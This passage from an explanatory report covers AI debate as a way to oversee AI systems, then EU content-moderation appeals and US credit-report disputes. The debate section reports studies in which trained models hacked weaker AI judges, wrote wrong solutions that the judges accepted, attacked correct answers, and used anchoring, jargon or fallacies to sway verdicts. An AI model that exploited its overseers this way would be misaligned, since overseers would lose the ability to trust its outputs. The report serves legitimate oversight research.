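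Escalation does not catch the 15,450 errors that both models make, because nobody opens those files. The lender should have officers judge a random sample of the files on which the models agreed, again without seeing the models' verdicts. In the example, about 1.6% of those files contain an error, so a sample of 3,000 would turn up around 48 errors if the officers caught them all. That is enough to show whether shared errors are becoming more common, for instance after a vendor replaces one of the models.

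## Debates between AI systems judged by non-experts

An officer who gets conflicting verdicts from two AI systems could have them debate before she decides. In an AI debate, two equally capable systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, hoping that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the judge only has to follow the dispute until it reaches a claim she can check.

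### How a debate narrows a question

In an example from Irving and colleagues, someone asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge who stopped here would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. Alice loses if she switches her answer to Hawaii partway through. The judge follows a single line of argument rather than a full list of each place's advantages, and if both sides argue well, that line should run through the most disputed points.

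For example, suppose Alice states the number of primes below one million, and the judge can do little more than add. Alice has to give a count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is also wrong, and Bob identifies it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

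In complexity theory, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in the class NP if one adviser gives her a proof to check. With two perfect debaters, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, which contains NP and is probably much larger. The theorem assumes that the judge makes no mistake in the final check and that the opposing debater can always find the wrong half of a false argument. Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy and say that whether people are good enough judges is an empirical question.

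Debate was proposed mainly as a way to train AI systems. A system would earn rewards for winning debates and later answer questions without debating. If lies usually lose, training should make the system more honest. A bank, for example, could also hold a debate about each disputed file, which is closer to what the experiments with human judges test.

Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single system, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced this comparison. Researchers typically make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time.

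### Carro's experiments with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test, with 507 human judgments across five experiments. Each question offered one true and one false statement about one of ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs. Participants chose a statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate, and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, which had three rounds of up to 100 words per side.

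In one debate, the first copy defended the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The second defended the false statement that the government had only funded exploratory research and then given up. Both wrote their opening arguments at the same time. The first cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976, and the American ban of 1973. The second argued that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". In the remaining two rounds, each could respond to the other's earlier arguments. Knowing about Concorde is enough to settle the debate, but participants were not allowed to look anything up, so those who had never heard of it had to judge from the arguments whether it was real.

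In the main debate experiment, with 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 people who talked to a consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The consultants still raised people's average confidence rating from 57 to 73.

The debate group started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing and finished only modestly above it. With 92 people, the margin of error on the final figure is about ±10 points, so the range includes 50%. Carro and colleagues balanced the sample so that about half the participants held a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among those participants and from 61.7% to 70.2% among the others. A public with fewer false beliefs would probably gain less from debate.

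Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. Reading alone raised their accuracy by 11.0 and 3.8 percentage points, though neither rise was statistically significant by itself. When these groups are pooled with the main experiment's group, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. About ten points is therefore a better estimate of the effect than the 16 points in the main experiment, where accuracy started unusually low.

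Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they learned from a debate to a related question. After reading a debate on one question, 58.4% correctly answered another question on the same topic. This was not significantly better than guessing, so it remains unclear whether people can transfer what they learn.

### Group votes

The highest accuracy came from pooling participants' votes. After collecting the data, Carro and colleagues sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met. The majority vote was correct in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

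Most of that gain came from reading the debate, since individuals in the pooled sample were already right 58.6% of the time. If three such people make independent mistakes, their majority should be right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 62.8% for p = 58.6%

which is almost exactly what the simple vote achieved. Weighting by confidence may have added a few more points, but with 72 groups the margin is about ±11. A lender would pay three officers instead of one for an improvement of perhaps four to seven points.

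Discussing a debate in small groups did not make judges more accurate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Judges should therefore vote separately.

### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject people already had strong opinions about. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims were true. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim using reference sources, and the judge could question them between rounds. Judges' accuracy rose by 6.9 points with debate and fell by 1.4 with consultancy. Sceptics gained about as much from debate as everyone else.

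The table compares the two studies. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, show how often people gave up a right answer or corrected a wrong one.

| | Judgments | Right before | Right after | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro, debate, main experiment | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 11% | 35% |
| Carro, debate, three groups pooled | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 16% | 35% |
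| Carro, consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 44% | 41% |
| Rahman, debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% | 15% | 45% |
| Rahman, consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% | 31% | 46% |

Consultants corrected wrong answers at least as often as debates did. Debate did better overall because far fewer people gave up right answers, presumably since a debater was there to defend those answers.

But the comparison puts consultancy at a disadvantage, because few organisations would use an adviser that is wrong half the time. In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37% when it defended a falsehood. If judges behaved the same way with a better consultant, one that was right about 70% of the time would have led them to the correct answer as often as the debates did. The hypothetical lender's model is right 97% of the time, so debating every file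 would waste effort. Debate is better suited to the files on which two models disagree, because errors are far more common there.

### Can AI judges replace people?

Training a model through debate can require far more verdicts than people can give, so developers would like to use a weaker AI model as the judge. Researchers disagree about how well this works. Rahman and colleagues consider AI judges promising supervisors when given personas modelled on different kinds of people. In their tests, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Carro and colleagues are much more doubtful. Of the five commercial models they tested without personas, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly after reading debates, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this may be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

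Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Even after its drop, Claude Sonnet 4 was right much more often than the people in Carro's experiments, probably because it had learned the facts in training. That doesn't show how well it would judge disputes about facts it doesn't know. To test this, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold false beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 then fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because a model may stick to a false belief only because it was instructed to. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used a cleaner test, in which the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. People outperformed AI judges in every format, but the models were older.

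Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution, a copy of it acted as a critic that was free to agree, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three pairs, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher at telling right solutions from wrong ones with the critic than under consultancy, which had no critic. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

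Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the pairs where debate did not help, the judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 31% with a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern resembles automation bias in people.

The critic's opening statement produced nearly all the benefit, and later rebuttals added almost nothing, so an organisation that only wants a verdict could ask for just one critique. Training may need more rounds, because Gould and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, found that longer debates made AI judges harder to exploit when the researchers selected arguments for their success with the judge.

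The main danger in training is that the model learns to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Without a critic, the trained model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and eventually fell. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy then held up. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

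In early runs, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. A 150-word limit solved this but left the critic less room to explain. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) saw a critic learn to attack every solution in harsh, unfounded terms. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, even though the solutions kept improving.

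AI judges look useful for training in fields like mathematics, where developers can compare a sample of verdicts with known answers. In a loan decision, an AI judge only provides a third model's opinion, and it may share the debaters' mistakes. It should replace a loan officer only if it does better than officers on the lender's own disputed files.

### Persuasive falsehoods

A debater that wins by persuading may learn rhetoric instead of honesty. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates between AI systems about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side tried to exploit a bias by repeating an early claim to anchor the judge, adding length, using jargon, or making fallacious arguments. Although the evidence in the story stayed the same, these tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage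 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) toward the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. No single tactic had a significant effect by itself.

An effect of that size would cancel most of the ten-point gain in Carro's pooled sample if only the dishonest side used such tricks. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so those in ordinary debates may be weaker, but a system trained to win could find stronger ones.

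Irving and colleagues reply that the opponent can expose a misleading argument, and that judges should punish a debater caught making one. In Liu's experiment, the opponent's speeches stayed the same when the other side's style changed, so nobody pointed out the tricks, and the results don't show how well this defence works. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) provides some evidence that honesty has an advantage, but this helps only when the model's belief is true.

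Another response is to stop rewarding advisers for winning. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), advisers could concede, and weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% in standard debate. However, the method assumes that the advisers are honest, and an overseer may be trying to find out whether they are.

### Arguments too long to check

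In the prime number example, Bob can find the error by recounting each half. In some arguments, he cannot locate the error. Suppose Alice divides a false claim into 100 smaller claims, of which 99 are true, and neither debater can tell which one is false. Bob knows that something is wrong, but if he challenges a claim at random, he has a 1% chance of picking the false one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls it the primary way debate could fail to give the answer that a complete examination would.

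*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a different game, in which Bob estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then has to show that a particular estimate is wrong. If she also cannot tell the false claim from the true ones, she cannot exploit Bob's uncertainty about it. The proof depends on assumptions about the argument and the debaters. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete test with trained language models and reported misaligned incentives, even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

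A debate can become too long for a lay judge to follow well before its length matters mathematically. Irving and colleagues worry about a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can keep only three in mind at a time. Carro's debates had six short statements, so they do not test this. A judge can avoid a wrong verdict by declining to decide. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* asked judges for probabilities so that they could express doubt about a confusing debate. In two of Carro's groups, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more after the debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments reached that level.

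### Biases that judges share

People also judge arguments by whether they already agree with the conclusion. In Carro's main experiment, most participants with a false general belief still chose the false statement after reading both sides. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, and teaching people to judge.

Several judges help only if they make different mistakes. If each of three officers has a 60% chance of falling for the same misconception, their majority will be wrong about 65% of the time, more often than one officer alone. Larger panels would be wrong even more often. Carro and colleagues found no significant benefit from enlarging panels of AI judges from three to seven. Discussion improved accuracy in seven-member panels that mixed different models and personas, but not in panels of copies of one model. An organisation should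 therefore choose judges with different backgrounds and check whether their errors differ too.

### Requirements for practical use

Debaters need evidence that the judge can inspect. They will both miss a mistake in a record they both rely on, so a lender would have to give them a second source, such as the applicant's bank statements. The lender should also show the loan officer the relevant entry, not just a debater's description of it. The critic's quality matters too, and Elasky and colleagues recommend finding out before deployment whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

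Debate must also lead to better decisions than reading the file alone. At the lender with an error correlation of 0.5, two models disagree on 29,100 files a year, and the first model is wrong in half of them. Officers who were right 70% of the time after a debate, roughly as in Rahman's study, would correct 10,185 errors and overturn 4,365 correct decisions. At 58.6%, as in Carro's pooled sample, they would correct 8,526 errors and overturn 6,024 correct decisions. Both accuracy rates are below the 80% assumed earlier for officers who used only the records. Rahman's judges spent about 11 minutes per case reading and questioning, which would take about 5,300 hours a year for this many files. The lender could test whether debates improve decisions enough to justify that time by adding them to a random half of the disputed files.

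The test should include planted cases in which one system defends a wrong answer as persuasively as it can. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) depend on two error rates that people must supply for each application: how often a check passes a false claim when the person does it properly, and how often the person does it wrongly. If these are 5% and 10%, a false claim could survive a check up to 15% of the time. A lender might accept that rate for a small loan, but a hospital could not accept it for a cancer diagnosis.

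A hospital would therefore need a safe fallback for debates that leave the judge unsure, such as another test or a specialist's opinion. It would also need a trial with its own clinicians, because the participants in Carro's and Rahman's studies judged general factual claims rather than patients' cases. The clinicians' expertise will probably not fully protect them, since dermatologists gave up correct answers after reading supporting citations.

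Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only on questions with a known answer. On a social media platform, moderators may disagree about whether a joke breaks a harassment rule, and two AI systems can argue about the post indefinitely without either saying anything false. Like the statistics course whose tutors disagreed about their AI assistant, the platform has to agree on a standard before it can count correct verdicts.

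## Appeals against content moderation decisions

Most disputes about moderation can be judged against an existing standard, because platforms write the rules that their moderators apply. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions in the EU enforced platforms' own terms rather than the law, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, lets users appeal decisions they think are wrong. It also requires platforms to publish figures on these appeals, so there is far more data on moderation than on bail or credit.

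Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a simple case in which Facebook removed an artistic nude by a Czech photographer, although the blurring over both nipples complied with Meta's rules. The photographer appealed to the centre, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions. It recommended restoring the photo for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. To win, the photographer had to know the picture and the rule, but not how Meta's software detects nudity.

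### What a person needs to know to contest a decision

A decision process is contestable if the people it affects can challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) observe that American proposals for regulating AI have concentrated on system-wide rules set in advance. They argue for adding an individual right to contest, modelled on due process, the legal principle that people are entitled to notice and a fair hearing.

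*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) says that a person may not need to understand an algorithm's internal logic to appeal a decision, depending on what she wants to contest. But it also describes a case in which people needed to know quite a lot. Houston's school district used a statistical system to evaluate teachers and dismissed some of them partly on that basis. The company behind the system kept its method secret, and the teachers persuaded a court that they could not meaningfully challenge a score that nobody would explain.

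Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, work out when she does. They look for evidence that should change a decision by the decision-maker's own standards, and identify three kinds:

- The system used false information about the person, and the correct information would lead to a different decision.
- The system ignored a fact that overrides its prediction, such as proof that a student accused of cheating did not cheat.
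- Other models with equally good support give conflicting predictions for the same person.

A lay person can often supply the first two kinds of evidence. The applicant with the paid-off debt has a receipt, and a user whose post contains a slur may be able to show that she was quoting an insult sent to her. Only the third kind requires access to models, so an organisation would have to look for it for her.

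Standard explanations of a model give weaker grounds for contesting a decision. Suppose an explanation shows that a loan applicant would have had a better chance if he had asked for a larger loan. This seems absurd and suggests that the model makes mistakes about people like him, but as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, it does not establish that the model was wrong about him.

A single person can't see errors that show up only across many cases, such as discrimination. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) found this concern in several of the 65 submissions it analysed from an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (Almada, 2019) argues that designers should plan for contestation at every stage of a system's life. If they add it at the end, people may lack the information they need to contest a decision,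 and human reviewers may introduce their own biases.

### The route under the Digital Services Act

A user who disagrees with a platform can go through four stages:

1. The platform sends a statement of reasons, which must explain why it removed or restricted the content, cite the law or rule it applied, and tell the user how to seek redress.
2. The user files an internal complaint, free of charge, within six months. The platform may not decide it solely by automated means.
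3. The user takes the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, which charges her little or nothing. The platform bears the cost of the procedure and must engage in good faith, but does not have to follow the ruling.
4. The user goes to court, which is slower and more expensive.

People who report a post can use the same route if the platform leaves it up. The published figures mix their complaints with those of people whose posts the platform removed, which complicates nearly every calculation below.

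The first two stages don't always give users what they need. Germany's regulator received 2,033 complaints about possible DSA violations in 2025, and heise online's *DSA Report* says people mainly objected to unclear removals and poor reasons for account suspensions. KPMG compared the annual audits that large platforms must commission. In 43% of them, the auditors gave a negative opinion on whether platforms promptly notified people who reported content and told them how to seek redress.

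A more serious problem is the appeal form itself. In October 2025 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram don't let users fully explain their appeals or submit evidence, as *EC finds Meta and TikTok breached transparency rules under DSA* reports. If that is right, the reviewer gets little more than the post that the software got, and doesn't get the user's knowledge of her own case, which is the main reason to expect appeals to work.

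### How many decisions people appeal

Between July and December 2025, the eight largest social media platforms submitted 630 million statements of reasons to the EU's public database (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*). The platforms' own reports for the same months total about 794 million actions. The two totals should match, but LinkedIn, Snapchat and YouTube listed many times more actions in their reports than in the database.

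In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the complaints in those reports. The main social media platforms received about 38 million, so users appealed roughly 5% to 6% of decisions. At TikTok the share was 6% to 9%, depending on which count of decisions one uses. Some complaints were about posts the platform had left up, so the share of removals that users appealed must be somewhat lower.

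| July to December 2025 | Number | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation decisions, eight social media platforms | 630–794 million | – |
| Internal complaints, main social media platforms | 38 million | 35% |
| Internal complaints with a known outcome, all very large platforms | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| Out-of-court disputes submitted | 14,989 | – |
| Out-of-court disputes decided | 7,770 | 85.5% |

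The third row includes online shops, which reverse far more decisions than social media platforms do (93.5% at SHEIN). It leaves out Google Search, which received 17.8 million complaints and published no outcomes. Over a longer period of two years, the Commission counts 165 million appealed decisions, of which platforms reversed 30%.

Very few users take a complaint beyond the platform to out-of-court dispute settlement. There was one such dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided, or one for roughly every 1,800 that users lost.

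### Why the reversal rate is not an error rate

TikTok reversed 46.2% of the complaints it decided and YouTube 9.6%. YouTube's lower rate does not show that it moderates more accurately, because a reversal rate depends heavily on who appeals. Suppose two platforms each remove a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly. Platform A hides its appeal form. Platform B puts a one-click button in every notice, so more people with good cases appeal, as do a great many with bad ones. Reviewers at both platforms grant 80% of the justified appeals and 2% of the others.

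| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals appealed | 10,000 (20%) | 20,000 (40%) |
| Right removals appealed | 9,500 (1%) | 190,000 (20%) |
| Wrong removals reversed | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Right removals reversed | 190 | 3,800 |
| Reversal rate | 42% | 9% |

The platforms make the same number of mistakes, but B corrects twice as many of them. Anyone who ranked the platforms by reversal rate would badly misjudge B's performance, whether they took a high rate as a sign of careless moderation or generous review.

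Reversals can still reveal something about errors. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, treat them as a minimum. If a platform reverses a removal on the original evidence, it has admitted one mistake. The total number of mistakes must be at least that large, however unrepresentative the people who appealed are. Suppose a platform promised in advance that no more than a share b of its removals would be wrong. It has broken the promise if

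(1 − ε) × R / D > b

where D is the number of removals, R the number of those it later reversed, and ε the share of reversals that were not real admissions of error, for instance because the platform restored a post out of goodwill or because the user supplied new evidence. With a million removals, 47,000 reversals and a promised maximum of 3%, the platform has missed its target unless more than 36% of its reversals were of that kind.

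A high number of reversals suggests that a platform makes many mistakes, but a low number may mean that it makes few mistakes, that few people appeal, or that reviewers reject good appeals. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform can lower the number by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any wrongful removals.

TikTok's figures show how hard it is for an outsider to apply the test. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions in late 2025, equivalent to between 2.8% and 4.2% of its decisions. It also reports that its automated moderation has a precision of 97.6%, which implies that only 2.4% of automated removals were wrong. The reversal rate is higher than this error rate, but the two may be consistent because they cover different decisions. Some of the reversals concerned posts that TikTok had left up, some will relate to decisions from before July, and the precision figure excludes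 decisions by people. Agarwal and colleagues consider this kind of mismatch the most likely explanation whenever reversals seem too numerous. An outsider could check only if TikTok published reversals for the same decisions that its precision figure covers.

The DSA does not oblige platforms to set an error target in advance, so there is usually no target to check their results against. It does not define "accuracy" either. A platform could lawfully define it as the share of decisions not overturned on appeal, in which case rejecting more appeals would make its moderation look more accurate.

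### Out-of-court bodies and missing evidence

Outside reviewers do not share a platform's training or its interest in looking accurate. By 2026 the EU had nine certified outside bodies. The Appeals Centre, one of the largest, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. About half were eligible, and the Centre took 65 days on average to decide a dispute.

The centre asks the platform for the disputed content and then judges whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may rule for the user by default. It issued default decisions in 72% of its more than 10,200 cases. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases where it could see the content.

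| Type of dispute | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left content up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

When default rulings are included, 88% of the centre's decisions went against the platform. Such rulings probably explain much of the 85.5% that Maynard found for all out-of-court bodies. They are evidence that platforms fail to cooperate, but little can be learned from them about how well platforms moderate.

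The 59% covers only disputes that a few thousand determined people and organisations chose to bring, so even this figure does not measure general accuracy. More than 1,000 of the cases about content left up came from three civil society groups, which look for clear violations. Still, the figure suggests that internal complaints leave many mistakes uncorrected, at least among the cases that people pursue.

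Users who lose their accounts get the least from this stage. Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes. Platforms sometimes say they cannot find the content, or send the text of the user's profile instead, which is of little use. When such a user wins by default, the platform does not have to restore the account, and nobody has examined whether the suspension was justified.

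### Rulings that platforms do not carry out

User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, tracks what happens after its decisions. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, two of whom work at User Rights, reports how often the platform ends up treating the content as User Rights thinks it should. The rate was 65% overall, nearly 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and cases in which the platform corrected itself early, so they overstate how often rulings change anything.

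The second measure is how often people who complain get what they asked for, which was in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and fewer than 7% at Meta's platforms. At Meta, then, this stage rarely provides a remedy, however good the ruling. Similarly, the Appeals Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three civil society groups' cases and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

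The step before a ruling works better than the rulings themselves. User Rights first forwards the user's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision immediately. This settled 36% of completed cases, though the share ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. Some of these users may have won only because a person at the platform finally read their explanation. If so, the platform could have reversed its decision weeks earlier by reading the explanation at the complaint stage.

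### People who do not appeal

Before the DSA, Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about moderation. Lyons and colleagues report that 230 had appealed a decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those 245 did not know how to appeal and others expected no reply, reasons unrelated to whether the platform was right.

Few people know about the out-of-court bodies. Hughes, who runs the Appeals Centre, writes in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026) that most people in the EU had never heard of such bodies when they opened in 2024. On the day the centre published its 2026 report, it received 128 disputes, its highest daily number from individuals. This is crude evidence, but it suggests that many people would appeal if platforms clearly told them they could.

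People who do complain may learn that it isn't worth the trouble. HateAid's *Rights Without Reach* (2025) describes a test in which the German organisation reported illegal posts to large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025 and challenged refusals to remove them. Arimont, a member of the European Parliament, writes in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) that 24% of HateAid's internal complaints succeeded in 2024, but only 7.2% in 2025. An ordinary user, with less experience than HateAid, would probably have given up sooner.

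Experience and status also matter when people first report a post. The Slovak group digiQ monitored hate speech in 2025 and found that platforms removed over 85% of illegal content flagged through channels reserved for expert organisations. According to INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, when digiQ used the ordinary channel, TikTok typically answered within half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content online, and the median wait on Facebook was 41 days.

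An appeal route therefore protects people with time, confidence and connections better than it protects others. Several of the Australian submissions proposed letting lawyers, public bodies or groups appeal on someone's behalf. The civil society cases at the Appeals Centre show that such appeals can at least secure a ruling.

### Appeals in bad faith

Making appeals easier also invites useless ones. A spammer loses nothing by contesting every removal, and each complaint takes up reviewers' time that could go to people with real grievances. Article 23 of the DSA lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones.

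Platforms used this power 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025, by Maynard's count. YouTube made 1.52 million of these suspensions, more than one for every five complaints it received. By contrast, all very large platforms together suspended 438 people for unfounded reports about other users' content.

YouTube rejected over 90% of its complaints and also decided which complainants were abusing the system. It may simply attract more spam. But if its reviewers wrongly reject a user's appeals several times, she may have her right to appeal suspended and no longer be counted in the statistics. Agarwal and colleagues rightly note that a rejected appeal does not prove that the user acted in bad faith. An outside auditor could check a random sample of a few hundred of these suspensions to see how many of the complaints were baseless.

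### What platforms disclose about their reviewers

Appeals still require skilled staff, because someone has to judge the user's argument. Very large platforms must report their moderators' qualifications and language skills, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. A reader might hope to learn from these reports whether better-trained reviewers make better decisions.

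Platforms' transparency reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) give little useful information about which languages their moderators can handle. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube listed 6,024 moderators as "language-agnostic" without explaining what they do. X reported more moderators proficient in English than it had moderators in total. Meta counts moderators who also work on content from outside the EU, so its figure for Spanish overstates how many people are available to users in Spain. INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* concludes from earlier reports that moderation capacity for smaller languages is very limited.

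That probably leads to mistakes. In disputes that digiQ brought, nearly all about hate speech in Slovak, the Appeals Centre disagreed with the platform 84% of the time, compared with 70% for hate speech cases overall. digiQ may have picked stronger cases than others did. Still, a course on how the classifier works would not teach a moderator Slovak slurs.

Under the EU's template, platforms report the accuracy, precision and recall of automatic removals, and most report precision above 90%. These figures do not measure how often human reviewers are right, either in first decisions or on appeal.

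Workload is easier to estimate roughly. TikTok's 15.4 million complaints in half a year would require about 300 full-time reviewers at one minute per complaint, or about 1,500 at five minutes. One minute may be enough to see that a nipple is blurred, but it is hardly enough to read an explanation, watch a video and look up the rule. Platforms could publish the median time per complaint alongside their headcounts, which would be more informative to users than the number of moderators with a given qualification.

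Platforms could also measure their reviewers' error rates directly. Agarwal and colleagues suggest having people re-examine a sample of granted appeals without knowing the outcome. Platforms should do the same with rejected appeals, since wrong rejections do more damage to users and never show up in the reversal rate. A platform could then give half its new reviewers extra training and compare the two groups' error rates. It would need outside assessors to detect misreadings of the rules that everyone at the company shares.

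### A checklist for designing an appeal route

Most of these points would suit a lender or a public agency as well as a platform.

- Tell the person what you decided, which content or record it was based on, and which rule you applied. Put the link to the appeal form in the same message.
- Ask what the system got wrong or left out, and let people attach evidence. Make sure the reviewer sees it together with the original content.
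- Give the case to someone who speaks the language, did not make the first decision, and has enough time. Have her record her own judgment before she sees the system's.
- Keep the disputed material until the last deadline for appeal has passed. If you cannot produce it for an outside reviewer, reverse the decision unless doing so would endanger someone.
- Set a deadline for carrying out reversals as well as for deciding appeals, and confirm to the user that you have done it.
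- Let organisations and representatives appeal for people who can't or won't do it themselves.
- Warn people before you restrict their right to appeal, restrict it only for a limited time, and have someone outside the appeals team check a sample of these restrictions.
- When an appeal succeeds, search for other cases with the same fault and correct those too. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that a single challenge can uncover a systemic error, and this is the only way an appeal can help someone who never filed one.
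- Publish, for the same set of decisions, how many you made, how many were open to appeal, how many people appealed and how many decisions you reversed. State your error target before the period begins.
- Review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. About 1,800 are enough to estimate an error rate of around 5% to within one percentage point, provided the assessors are reliable.

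## Credit report disputes and who enforces them

American credit bureaus have had to handle disputes since 1970, when Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so credit files are the longest-running test of whether a right to contest works at scale. The three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect records of people's debts and sell them to lenders, employers and landlords. If a bureau still lists a debt that a loan applicant paid off last year, he has to get the bureau to correct it, or the next lender will see the same mistake.

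The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, spent nearly a year trying to get her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan removed from her credit report. The loan had lowered her credit score by about 85 points. Its account manager confirmed that she didn't owe it, but all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. She then sent the manager's letter to TransUnion by certified mail, and TransUnion answered by postcard that it did not believe the request came from her. A course on credit reports would probably have done little to help Sheppard, since she already handled other people's finances professionally.

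### How a dispute works

The federal regulator, the CFPB, investigated how Equifax handles disputes and reached a settlement with it in January 2025. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), which makes the settlement legally binding, describes the usual steps:

1. The consumer disputes an entry online, by phone or by post, and can attach documents.
2. Within five business days, the bureau notifies the company that supplied the data, such as a bank or debt collector. An electronic form gives one or two numeric codes for the type of dispute, and sometimes a short description.
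3. The supplier investigates and sends back a two-digit code, which tells the bureau to keep, change or delete the entry.
4. The bureau updates the file and sends the consumer the result. It normally has 30 days for the whole investigation, and must delete anything it cannot verify.

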